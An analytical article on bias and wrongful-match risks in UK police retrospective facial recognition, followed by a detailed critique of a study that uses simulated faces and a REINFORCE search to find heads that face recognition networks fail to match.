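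The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined the safeguards for retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the police term for this kind of search, and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes people who shouldn't be in the database to false matches.

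These findings weaken the Home Office's defence, though they don't show that officers usually act on wrong matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. Two elected police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, said it seemed clear that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

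### What police and government changed

After the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) published its report, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked for the inspection. The Home Office had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. NPL evaluated it in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), and the Home Office said in December 2025 that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance".

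That is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because NPL also found no statistically significant variation in the old algorithm's false positives at 0.85, and police chose a lower setting. Lord Alton, chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias and how many people they had arrested after a mistaken match. Newer software can also have large gaps between demographic groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, cites research on the top-performing system as of March 2025, whose false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

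The replacement has been slow to arrive. The Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, says forces can roll it out "from next year". CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with 74 per cent returning at least one possible match. That is far above the 14 per cent under the higher threshold in 2024, which suggests that police still use a lower threshold.

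The government also plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race by law, and to set up a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force that breaks the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said it left open who will judge whether a particular technology works well enough, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

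### What a simulator could have exposed

NPL could find this weakness with ordinary photographs because it knew each volunteer's ethnicity, sex and age and reported results for each group separately. The photographs existed by 2022, so officials could have had these findings earlier without any new method.

A simulated test built only on same-person pairs, like the one by Ruiz and colleagues, would not have measured the false positives, which are matches between different people. It could have examined the missed matches, such as the 17 per cent of searches for Black men that failed at 0.90. NPL's photographs don't show how much of that failure rate came from skin tone, lighting or something else. In a simulator, a tester could keep the head and pose fixed, change only the skin or the light, and see which lowers the similarity score. The tester could also try the steep camera angles and bad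 lighting of CCTV, which NPL's pictures mostly lacked.

To look for false matches, the tester would have to render many people and search for two clearly different heads whose match score is above the threshold. Finding such a pair would prove that the software can confuse strangers, which police already knew. They needed the false match rate for each group, and a search for the worst case doesn't estimate rates. Estimating them would take a large simulated database with a realistic mix of faces.

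The simulator that Ruiz and colleagues used is poorly suited to estimating how often the software mistakes one Black woman for another, because its skin textures come mostly from Europeans. If its simulated Black women varied less than real ones, the software might confuse them only because the simulator had made them too alike, as probably happened with the invented people in ControlFace10k. The simulator could also leave out the features that make the software confuse real Black women, and the simulated error rate would then be too low. A tester would need photographs of real Black women to find out which had happened.

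## Two deliberately weakened networks tested on simulated faces

Before searching for unknown weaknesses, Ruiz and colleagues checked their face simulator by deliberately giving networks a weakness and seeing whether simulated faces revealed it. They removed faces turned far to one side from the photographs used to train two networks, and trained a third on all the photographs. Then they showed all three the same rendered heads.

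### Removing one side of the face

The photographs came from CASIA-WebFace, a training collection of about 491,000 pictures. Ruiz and colleagues measured how far each face was turned using DECA, a program that estimates the shape and pose of a head from a single photograph. On their yaw scale, −1 is a full profile in one direction, 0 is frontal and 1 is a full profile in the other. They removed every photograph with a yaw of −0.5 or lower for one network, which left about 440,000, and every photograph with a yaw of 0.5 or higher for the other, which left about 449,000. If DECA's figures follow the same scale as the simulator's, each cut falls at about 45 degrees.

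Filtering therefore removed about a tenth of each weakened network's training data. The negative-filtered network was still trained on about 42,000 faces with a high positive yaw, and the positive-filtered network on about 51,000 with a high negative yaw.

Ruiz and colleagues made 25 heads with FLAME and the Basel textures by varying the first shape component and the first texture component in even steps. They stayed within one standard deviation of the average, so none of the heads is unusual. Each network compared a frontal rendering of each head with renderings of the same head at yaws from −1 to 1. Because both images show the same head, a lower cosine similarity is worse. The researchers did not use a search algorithm, so the experiment tests whether the simulator can reveal a weakness to someone who already knows where to look.

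### What the rendered heads revealed

Each weakened network did worst on the side missing from its training photographs. Ruiz and colleagues plotted average similarity against yaw for all three networks and measured the area between the normal network's curve and each weakened network's curve. The area is larger when the gap between the curves is wider or covers more angles. They also measured the gap at three angles.

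| Network compared with the normal one | Area, yaw −1 to −0.5 | Area, −0.5 to 0.5 | Area, 0.5 to 1 | Gap at −1 | Gap at 0 | Gap at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-filtered | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Positive-filtered | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The areas have no stated unit. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so the area over an interval half a unit wide could not exceed 1 on the plotted scales. The reported areas are therefore useful only for comparison with one another. The middle interval is twice as wide as the outer ones. After adjusting for width, the average gap on the filtered side is about six times the gap in the middle for both networks.

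The gaps of 0.18 and 0.16 at full profile are large compared with the match threshold of 0.298 for Ruiz and colleagues' base model, and losses of that size could easily turn an accepted pair into a rejected one. They report similarity scores here, but not how many pairs each network would reject. The experiment also doesn't test whether the weakened networks give lower scores to pairs of different people seen in profile. If they do, a lower threshold for profile pictures might recover some of the lost matches.

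All three networks perform almost identically on frontal faces, which is weak evidence that the damage was confined to turned heads, because at a yaw of 0 the second rendering is practically the same picture as the first. Almost any network would give that pair a score close to 1. The unfiltered side is a better comparison, and the results there are mixed.

### Why the other side suffered too

The negative-filtered network also did worse than the normal network on the positive side, with a gap of 0.10 at full profile, even though it had trained on plenty of faces turned that way. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the normal network's general advantage to its larger training set. That probably explains the small gaps in the middle, but it can't fully explain the gap on the positive side, because the positive-filtered network also had less data and trailed by only 0.01 on its own unfiltered side.

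Another possible cause is that networks treat the two profiles of a face as partly interchangeable. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) gave networks images of objects rendered from nine angles between −90 and 90 degrees and compared each network's internal responses. In the later layers of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the left and right profiles of a face produced similar responses, while a frontal view produced a different one. They found the same pattern in a network trained to identify faces and in ResNet50, the design on which Ruiz and colleagues based their main model.

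Their explanation is that a network that learns to recognise symmetrical things comes to represent a mirrored picture by a mirrored pattern of activity. Its later layers then combine activity from across the whole picture, which discards most of the information about which side a feature was on. Photographs of one profile would therefore help such a network recognise the other, and removing them would make it worse at recognising both.

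This would explain some spill-over, but it should affect both weakened networks about equally, and the spill-over was unequal. The negative-filtered network had lost somewhat more photographs, which may have contributed to the difference, and so may chance. Training starts from random values, so two networks trained on identical data come out slightly different, and Ruiz and colleagues compare only one network of each kind. Their significance tests compare the scores of these networks and don't measure how much the scores would change if they were retrained. Several networks of each kind would be needed to tell whether the asymmetry is real.

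The spill-over makes the planted weakness harder to identify at the positive full profile than at the negative one. At the negative full profile, the network that had never trained on such faces scored 0.17 below the other weakened network, but the difference at the positive full profile was only 0.06.

### The assumption that links simulation to photographs

Ruiz and colleagues write their assumption that simulated failures carry over to real faces as a condition on the loss, L:

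P( |L(simulated sample) − L(real counterpart)| < ε ) > θ

The real counterpart is a photograph of a scene that matches the simulator parameters. Here ε is small and θ is a probability close to 1, so under this condition the two losses are nearly always close.

Even a good simulator reliably predicts failures only for simulated pairs that score well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.298, and similarity scores for simulated and real pairs differ by less than 0.05 at least nine times in ten. If a simulated pair scores 0.20, its real counterpart will usually score below 0.25 and fail as well. A simulated pair that scores 0.28 is less informative, since the real pair could score 0.32 and pass.

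The condition also has to hold for the particular settings that a search finds, not just for most settings. Imagine a simulator that is accurate except at one setting in 20, where it draws an unnatural jaw that lowers the network's similarity scores. A search for low similarity will favour those settings, so most of the failures it returns could be artefacts of the simulator. The tests on the weakened networks can't show how serious this problem is, because Ruiz and colleagues chose the 25 heads in advance and kept them close to average.

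### Why a general theorem does not settle the matter

There is a mathematical limit on how far a model's error can change between two kinds of data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for problems such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Applied to simulated and real faces, it reads:

real error ≤ simulated error + d + label disagreement

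The last term measures how often the correct answer would differ between the two settings. It should be close to zero here, because two pictures of one person are a same-person pair whether a camera or a program made them. The difficult term is d, which measures how different simulated images are from real ones. It is twice the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that a simulated image belongs to the set and the probability that a real one does.

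If real and simulated images have the same distribution, d is 0 and the real error can exceed the simulated error by at most the label term. But suppose some detail of skin or hair appears in every photograph and in no rendering. The set of images with that detail then contains all the real images and none of the simulated ones, so d is 2. The theorem's upper bound on the real error is then at least 2, which is uninformative because an error rate never exceeds 1.

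Ben-David and colleagues themselves point out two weaknesses of d. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a limited sample of arbitrary data, and it is too strict because it counts differences between images that would never affect the model's answers. They replace it with a measure that counts only differences on which two models of the chosen type could disagree, and that a tester can estimate from unlabelled images.

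That helps with average error, but Ruiz and colleagues need something more specific. They want a particular simulated failure to tell them about particular real faces, and two collections can have similar average errors while the model fails on different people in each. The theorem also sets an upper limit on real error, whereas someone who has found simulated failures wants a lower limit. Exchanging the two domains gives one:

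real error ≥ simulated error − d − label disagreement

This is just as empty when d is 2. Ruiz and colleagues therefore rely on their condition about matched samples, and they have to test that condition by experiment.

### The missing test on real profiles

Ruiz and colleagues present the weakened networks as a case where the condition holds. In the *Supplementary Material* to their paper, they go further and say that pose affects performance similarly in the real and simulated worlds. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they trained the networks on photographs but tested them only on renderings, which leaves no real-world loss to compare with the simulated one.

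The result is still useful. Leaving some angles out of a set of real photographs weakened the networks on rendered heads, mostly at those same angles. This pattern would be hard to explain if the networks processed renderings in a way unrelated to how they process photographs. But the experiment began with a known real weakness and looked for it in simulation, whereas a tester needs to infer real weaknesses from simulated failures. A simulator might reveal every real weakness and also produce many failures that no photograph would cause. The 0.10 gap on the negative-filtered network's unfiltered side could be one of these failures or a real side effect of the missing photographs.

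A direct test would have been fairly simple. CMU Multi-PIE, the laboratory collection, has photographs of the same people with labelled head poses. Running all three networks on its frontal and turned photographs would have given three real curves to compare with the simulated ones. Existing results on photographs don't replace this test. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023), every network was less accurate on frontal-profile pairs than on frontal pairs, but that doesn't show whether a network that missed one side in training fails on photographs of that side in the way the simulator predicts.

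Head pose is also the easiest factor to test. The supplement says it was chosen because software can estimate pose from a photograph, a simulated angle corresponds directly to a real one, and a single number is easy to plot. Face shape and skin texture have none of these advantages. They have dozens of components, so a tester would need an enormous collection of photographs to find a real person close to a given simulated head. The supplement calls checking simulated failures against real data the most challenging part of this research. Success with yaw therefore provides limited support for the later searches, which mostly look for failures in shape and texture.

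The planted weakness was also unusually large, because it came from removing nearly every example of a whole range of poses. A weakness caused by a slight shortage of some kind of face might be hard to distinguish from the simulator's own errors.

### Earlier experiments with missing poses

Adam Kortylewski, one of the paper's authors, had already used simulated faces to study gaps in training data. In *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017), he, Egger and colleagues used the Basel Face Model to create 30 simulated people, and trained AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16 to tell them apart. When the training images covered only yaws from −90 to 0 degrees, AlexNet recognised 81.8 per cent of test images across the full range and VGG-16 86.9 per cent. Even if AlexNet made no mistakes on the side it had trained on, it must have recognised at least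 about 64 per cent of images on the other side, compared with about 3 per cent for guessing. Training on one side therefore carried over partly to the other, consistent with the spill-over in the later experiment, although the unseen half includes nearly frontal views, which are easy.

In another test, half the people appeared only from the left during training and half only from the right. The networks had now seen every pose but did only slightly better than when everyone lacked the same side, so training on some people in profile barely helped them recognise others in profile. Missing light directions did much less harm than missing poses. Both networks recognised over 93 per cent of frontal faces when half the light directions were absent from training. The simulator may have made this too easy, because it didn't draw hard shadows or the shadows a face casts on itself.

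Kortylewski and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with Multi-PIE photographs of 30 people. In one, they trained the networks only on faces at −45, 0 and 45 degrees. As with the simulated faces, VGG-16 did much better than AlexNet at the angles in between, and both did badly beyond 45 degrees. The other experiment, on missing light directions, also gave a similar result. These tests are closer to the comparison that Ruiz and colleagues left out, because they include real faces, but each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image. Kortylewski and colleagues call the tests a proof of concept, and they didn't repeat the one-sided yaw experiment on photographs.

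They later examined whether training on simulated faces helps with real ones. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues, 2019), a network trained only on a million rendered faces scored 88.9 per cent on the laboratory pictures in Multi-PIE, close to the 91.2 per cent of a network trained on photographs. The gap was much larger on the news photographs in LFW, where the first network scored 80.1 per cent and the second 94.1. They list facial hair, partly covered faces, the inside of the mouth and detailed skin texture among the things that the face models behind such renderings leave out.

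Their technical report, *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues, 2018), gives the clearest evidence that simulated pose matters for real photographs. They trained networks on rendered faces and then on photographs, and tested them on IJB-A, a varied collection from the same series as IJB-B and IJB-C. At a threshold that allowed one false match in ten, a network whose rendered faces covered all yaws accepted 92.4 per cent of same-person comparisons. When they limited the rendered faces to within 35 degrees of frontal, that fell to 82.7 per cent, below the 86.8 per cent of a network trained on photographs alone. The IJB-A figures combine all poses, so they don't show whether the improvement came from photographs of turned heads.

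## A search for simulated faces that a network fails to match

After testing networks that they had deliberately weakened, Ruiz and colleagues used their main experiments to look for flaws they had not planted, in four networks trained on the full CASIA-WebFace dataset. This time a program chose each new face based on the network's scores for the faces already tried. On a network that scores 99.1 per cent on LFW, 64 of 100 runs ended with a face that the network failed to match.

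### One round of the search

The search samples lists of simulator parameters, ρ, from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with current mean μ and a variance of 0.05 for each parameter, which is a standard deviation of about 0.22. The variance is fixed, so the search adjusts only μ.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw K lists of parameters from the Gaussian.
2. Render two images of each face, one frontal and one turned, with the same shape and skin.
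3. Run the network on both images and compute the cosine similarity of the embeddings.
4. If any pair scores below the match threshold, stop and return that face.
5. Otherwise, move μ towards the draws with the lowest similarity and begin again.

A run stops after 200 iterations if it has found nothing. Without step 5, the search would be ordinary random testing in a small neighbourhood. Ruiz and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule, to decide how far and in which direction to move μ.

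The rule needs a reward, R(ρ), which is higher for the faces a tester wants. Write J(μ) for the average reward of faces drawn around μ, and π(ρ) for the probability density of the Gaussian at ρ. The gradient of J is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. REINFORCE gives it as

∇J(μ) = E[ R(ρ) ∇ log π(ρ) ]

This follows because J is the integral of π(ρ)R(ρ), and the derivative of π is π times the derivative of log π. Only π depends on μ, so the tester doesn't have to differentiate R and needs only its value for each face, not a formula for it.

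For a Gaussian, ∇ log π(ρ) is (ρ − μ)/σ², where σ² is the variance. With K draws, the estimate becomes

gradient ≈ (1/K) Σ (R(ρₖ) − b) (ρₖ − μ) / σ²

The baseline, b, is a typical reward. Subtracting it from each reward moves the mean towards draws with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose a tester varies a single parameter and μ is 0. The search draws 0.2 and −0.2, and the two faces give similarities of 0.45 and 0.55. Both are well above a threshold of 0.298, so the search continues. The reward is minus the similarity, and the baseline is −0.5.

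| Draw | Similarity | Reward | Reward minus baseline | (Draw − mean) / variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.05 | −4 | 0.2 |

The average of the two products is 0.2. It is positive, so the mean moves up, towards the face with the lower similarity. With a step size of 0.1, the new mean is 0.02.

The estimate is slightly below the true slope. If similarity falls in a straight line between the two draws, it drops by 0.1 over a distance of 0.4, which is a slope of 0.25. The estimate is lower because these draws lie slightly nearer the mean than a typical draw does. The estimate would average 0.25 over many rounds.

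The baseline made no difference here because the draws were symmetrical, which they usually aren't. If the search had drawn 0.2 and 0.1 on the same straight line, the similarities would have been 0.45 and 0.475. Without a baseline, both rewards would be negative, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a negative reward makes the rule lower the probability of whatever produced it. The estimate would be −1.375, and the mean would move away from the harder faces. With a baseline of −0.5, the estimate would be 0.125, and the mean would move toward them.

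Estimates become much noisier as the number of parameters grows, because the search changes all of them at once and gets only one similarity score per face. If 62 parameters affect the similarity equally and linearly, the estimate of one slope from a single face has a standard deviation about eight times the slope. Averaging over many faces reduces the noise, but each extra face has to be rendered. A baseline helps only partly, and *Model-Based Policy Gradients with Parameter-Based Exploration by Least-Squares Conditional Density Estimation* (2013) describes REINFORCE updates as unreliable because of this noise even when one is used.

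### Why the search estimates slopes instead of calculating them

Calculating the slopes would be more direct. Software can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a network's output, as it does for the network's weights during training. If it could also calculate how each parameter affects the pixels, one calculation would give all 62 slopes without sampling noise.

Ordinary rendering makes it difficult to compute gradients through a simulator. Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020) explain in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* that a traditional renderer colours each pixel according to the nearest triangle of the mesh. As a nose grows slightly longer, a pixel just outside its outline switches abruptly from showing the cheek behind it to showing the nose, so there is no useful gradient at that point. Ruiz and colleagues write that they use REINFORCE because simulators in general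 are not differentiable, and they treat theirs as a black box that returns only images.

Their own simulator didn't strictly require this, because PyTorch3D, which they used for rendering, is differentiable. It blends the influence of several triangles on each pixel and lets a triangle's influence fade towards its edge, so abrupt changes in pixel values become gradual. FLAME's shape space is linear, which makes its gradients easy to calculate.

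Ruiz, the lead author, later used a different simulator with Bellver and other colleagues to search for body shapes that a network measures wrongly from silhouettes (*Human Body Measurement Estimation with Adversarial Augmentation*, 2022). They calculated the gradient directly through the renderer, the body model and the network, and used it to adjust ten shape parameters.

REINFORCE is still the more widely applicable method, although the tester has to render many more faces. It works with a non-differentiable game engine, and it would work on a commercial face recognition product that returns a score but whose network is private.

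### A reward with the wrong sign

Taken literally, the formulas published by Ruiz and colleagues describe a search for faces that the network matches easily. They define the reward as the negative of the loss and then maximise that reward, which favours faces with a low loss, where the network is right. Reading "loss" as cosine similarity would correct the reward but make the stopping rule wrong. The rule ends the search when the loss is above the threshold, so the search would stop at a high similarity.

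The formula probably came from *Learning To Simulate* (Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker, 2018), which used the same rule, with the same fixed variance of 0.05, to choose traffic scenes for training a network. The goal there was to make the trained network accurate, so a reward equal to the negative loss was correct. The sign should have changed for testing, where the goal is to find faces that the network fails to match.

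This looks like a mistake in the write-up rather than in the experiments, since the similarities fell a long way during the face searches. Ruiz and colleagues make a similar slip when they describe "a large increase in the average cosine similarity" under the search, although their table shows a large decrease.

### Searching 30 parameters

In the smaller experiment, Ruiz and colleagues varied 15 shape and 15 texture parameters, each within two standard deviations of the average. Every pair consisted of a frontal view and a full profile. They tested their base model, a version of ResNet50 trained with ArcFace, using a match threshold of 0.298.

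| Method | Faces or runs | Accuracy (%) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random faces | 100 faces | 99 | 0.518 |
| Search | 100 runs | 36 | 0.263 |

Ruiz and colleagues point out that the network's 99 per cent accuracy on random simulated faces is very close to its 99.1 per cent on LFW. The resemblance is mostly a coincidence. Half of LFW's pairs show different people, and most of its faces are nearly frontal, while each simulated pair shows one person from the front and the side. The 99 per cent is also based on only 100 faces, one of which the network failed to match, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 5 per cent.

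The simulator, network and allowed range were the same in both rows, but a test with random faces gave almost no sign of the failures that most of the searches found.

### Searching 62 parameters

The larger experiment doubled the number of shape and texture parameters to 30 each and added two for pose. The head could turn by up to 90 degrees to either side and nod by up to 22.5 degrees up or down. Three of the four networks tested use ResNet50, two of them in the same version, and the fourth uses the smaller MobileNet. The networks were trained with either ArcFace or the similar CosFace. All four score between 98.85 and 99.1 per cent on LFW.

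Ruiz and colleagues compared the search with three simpler methods. Uniform sampling draws every value in the allowed range with equal probability. Gaussian sampling draws from a normal distribution centred on the average face, with a standard deviation of half the width of the range. Random optimisation usually means taking a random step from the current face and keeping it if the score improves. They drew 1,000 faces with each sampling method, and ran random optimisation and the search 100 times each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average similarity in brackets.

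| Network | Threshold | Search | Random optimisation | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.298 | 49 (0.282) | 93 (0.414) | 99.3 (0.695) | 99.9 (0.766) |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.237 | 57 (0.281) | 86 (0.318) | 99.6 (0.637) | 99.9 (0.696) |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.292 | 34 (0.305) | 73 (0.348) | 97.7 (0.663) | 99.8 (0.738) |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0.294 | 58 (0.372) | 96 (0.454) | 99.8 (0.751) | 100 (0.825) |

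The search brought the average similarity below the threshold for only the first of the four networks (0.282 against 0.298), although Ruiz and colleagues write that it did so for all four. For the other three, the average is above the threshold because it includes failed runs, many of which ended with a low similarity that still counted as a match.

Random faces score higher here than in the smaller experiment, with an average of 0.766 for the base model compared with 0.518. Many of the heads are now only slightly turned, and those pairs are easy to match. The search has to find a difficult pose as well as a difficult face, so some of its successes may be due more to turning the head towards profile than to changing the face's shape or skin. Running the search with the pose fixed at several angles would have separated these causes.

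The networks also differed in how often they failed on simulated faces, which their very similar LFW scores gave no reason to expect. Among 1,000 Gaussian faces, the SE-CBAM network failed on 23 and MobileNet on 2, a difference too large to put down to chance. The search and random optimisation also succeeded most often against the SE-CBAM network and least often against MobileNet.

### The faces it found

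Ruiz and colleagues report that many of the faces the networks failed to match have a long nose or a tucked-in jaw. The skin is often very pale or very dark, and the face may be asymmetrical.

The jaw is the best explained of these. In the *Supplementary Material*, the researchers plotted the faces they found by their first four shape components. Failures occurred across a wide range of values for components 1 and 2, which roughly control the face's height and width, but few occurred where components 3 and 4 were near average. Changes in components 3 and 4 are barely noticeable from the front, but in profile component 3 makes part of the head protrude and component 4 pulls the jaw in. The network therefore has to match a frontal image with a side view whose most distinctive feature barely shows from the front.

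Some of the failures may therefore come from pairs that are hard for anyone to judge. The label "same person" is certain, but if the frontal image contains little evidence about the jaw, a careful human examiner might reject the pair too. Showing the same pairs to people would help to distinguish these cases from weaknesses in the network.

The simulator's textures come mostly from Europeans, so a very dark face is at the limit of what it can generate and may not look like a real person with dark skin. The finding about skin therefore doesn't measure how well the networks recognise any ethnic group.

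A feature's presence in many failed faces does not prove that it caused the failures. The search changes all the parameters together, so some may drift to extreme values without having much effect. A tester could check this by setting one parameter of a failed face back to average and measuring the similarity again. If the pair still failed with an average skin colour, the unusual skin colour was not necessary for the failure.

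### Sticking at the edges

Drift towards extreme values is also the main reason the search fails. According to the supplement, most unsuccessful runs end at the edges of the allowed range, at faces that are hard to match but still score above the threshold. The search has trouble leaving these edges, especially with more parameters. The supplement gives the edges as −3 and 3, but the paper gives a limit of two standard deviations for its experiments.

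One likely cause is how the rule handles a limit. Suppose the program replaces any value above 2 with 2, and the mean for one parameter has reached 2.5. With a standard deviation of 0.22, nearly every draw is above 2, so the simulator almost always renders 2. Differences in similarity then come almost entirely from the other parameters, and the search gets little information about whether to lower this mean.

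This might help explain why the success rate against the base model fell from 64% with 30 parameters to 51% with 62. The added pose parameters and noisier gradient estimates could also account for the drop.

A tester could discourage extreme faces by changing the reward. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which covers tests of aircraft and self-driving cars, describe search objectives that include a penalty for unlikely conditions. For faces, the penalty could grow with the squared distance from the average head:

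reward = −similarity − λ (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … )

Here each ρ is measured in standard deviations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable λ, the search would rank a failure on a fairly ordinary face above one on a face with thirty unusual features. Failures on ordinary faces would matter more to someone running a border gate.

### What 49 per cent accuracy means

"Accuracy" means two different things in the table. For the uniform and Gaussian methods, it is the share of faces the network matched correctly. For the search, it is the share of runs that failed to find an error. The search's accuracy of 49 per cent means that 51 of 100 runs found an error, each within 200 batches of faces. It does not mean that the network rejects half the faces in any population, real or simulated.

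The figure also depends on how many iterations the search is allowed, so it is partly a measure of the search. With a limit of 20 instead of 200, fewer runs would have succeeded and the "accuracy" would have been higher for the same network. With a much higher limit, it would probably have been lower.

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification means finding any input that makes a system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means searching for the most probable failure. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system will fail in real conditions, which is the average risk when each error counts as 1.

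Ruiz and colleagues carried out falsification, which is the search for inputs that make a system fail. Corso and colleagues distinguish this from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Only the last task would produce an error rate, and they regard it as important for certification. It requires a probability for each face and pose, which the search by Ruiz and colleagues never uses.

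A search can help estimate the probability of failure through importance sampling. The tester draws faces from a distribution π that produces many failures, then gives each failure a weight of p(ρ)/π(ρ), where p is its probability in real conditions. A failure that is a thousand times more likely under π than in real conditions counts for a thousandth as much. The narrow Gaussian in this search would be a poor choice for π because it covers one small part of the space and could miss most of the failures elsewhere. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes this estimate its main goal, on the grounds that a method that maps the failures well enough to estimate their probability will also find individual failures and the most likely one.

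*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave others unexplored. Running the search 100 times reduces this problem, and the failures are scattered across the first two shape components, which suggests that the runs reached different faces. But each run stops at the first failure it finds, so it doesn't show how much worse the network could do on similar faces.

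### Whether the search beats random draws

Ruiz and colleagues call the search "400% more sample efficient than random sampling" for the base model. They compare 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, or about one every 247, with one failure in 1,000 uniform draws. The search therefore found failures roughly four times as often as uniform sampling, which is strictly about 300 per cent more.

A single failure is too little evidence for a precise ratio. If uniform sampling found failures as often as the search did, 1,000 draws would contain about four on average, but would contain one or none about 9 per cent of the time.

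The choice of comparison matters more, because the search's claimed advantage disappears against Gaussian sampling, the stronger of the two random methods. Gaussian sampling found 7 failures in 1,000 draws on the same network. At that rate, 12,587 draws would find about 88, while the search found 51. Seven failures are too few to prove that Gaussian sampling is better for the base model.

A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of attempts. If a proportion p of random faces cause a failure, the chance that 200 draws include at least one is

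1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

The first two columns of numbers below are the success rates that Ruiz and colleagues measured. The last two come from applying this formula to their results for random faces.

| Network | Search (%) | Random optimisation (%) | 200 Gaussian draws (%) | 200 uniform draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 51 | 7 | 75 | 18 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 43 | 14 | 55 | 18 |
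| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 66 | 27 | 99 | 33 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 42 | 4 | 33 | 0 |

Drawing 200 Gaussian faces would do better than the search against three of the four networks. Most of these estimates are rough because they come from only 2 to 7 failures, but the SE-CBAM estimate comes from 23, and the gap there is wide. The zero for MobileNet means only that 1,000 uniform draws produced no failure.

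This comparison assumes that each iteration of the search tests one face, but the published algorithm draws K faces per iteration, and Ruiz and colleagues never give K. If K was 4, the 12,587 iterations involved about 50,000 faces, and the search found one failure per thousand faces, the same rate as uniform sampling. If K was 10, the search's rate was considerably lower. A count of the faces rendered for each method would show which one found failures at a higher rate.

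Gaussian sampling, however, probably succeeds because it produces so many extreme values, and the search often ends up among extreme values too. With a standard deviation of half the range, about a third of Gaussian values fall outside the limits, which is about 19 of the 60 shape and texture parameters in a typical face. If the program kept these values, many of the Gaussian failures are on faces more extreme than any the search could use. If it moved them back to the limits, a typical face would still be farther from the average than all but a few people in a million. Uniform sampling produces less extreme faces, though even a typical one is farther from the average than about 95 per cent of the heads that count as normal under the model.

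The search also used most of its iterations on runs that failed. If each of the 49 unsuccessful runs against the base model used all 200 iterations, they account for 9,800 of the 12,587 iterations. That leaves 2,787 for the 51 successful runs, or about 55 each. Restarting a run elsewhere once it got stuck at an edge might have made the search much more efficient without changing the update rule.

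### Only one kind of error

The search can find only false non-matches. A network that gave every pair of images a similarity of 1 would therefore pass the test perfectly, even though a border gate using it would let any stranger through.

This complicates the result for MobileNet, which looks the most robust of the four. It also gives the highest similarities to random simulated pairs, with an average of 0.825 under uniform sampling. It may recognise a turned head better than the others, or it may give high scores to rendered faces in general, including those of different people, because they lack hair and share the same smooth skin. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by scoring pairs of clearly different heads. If MobileNet also scored those pairs highly, it would need a higher threshold on simulated faces, and more of its same-person pairs would then fail.

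The networks are also modest by current standards. Ruiz and colleagues trained all four on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of about 491,000 photographs, and ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. An LFW score of 99.1 per cent means about 54 errors in 6,000 pairs, while the 15 more recent networks that Wu and colleagues tested average about 13. A network trained on far more faces in profile might match many of the pairs that these four failed to match. The search needs only similarity scores, so it could run unchanged on such a network, but we can't infer how often it would succeed from its results on the older ones.

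### Where a search is still worth running

The comparison with random optimisation is the best evidence that the update rule helps. Both methods start from a face and try to make it harder to match. Against the base model, the search succeeded in 51 runs and random optimisation in 7. Against MobileNet, the figures were 42 and 4. Ruiz and colleagues don't report how many faces random optimisation tried, so part of the gap could come from one method trying more faces than the other, but the search succeeded more often against every network.

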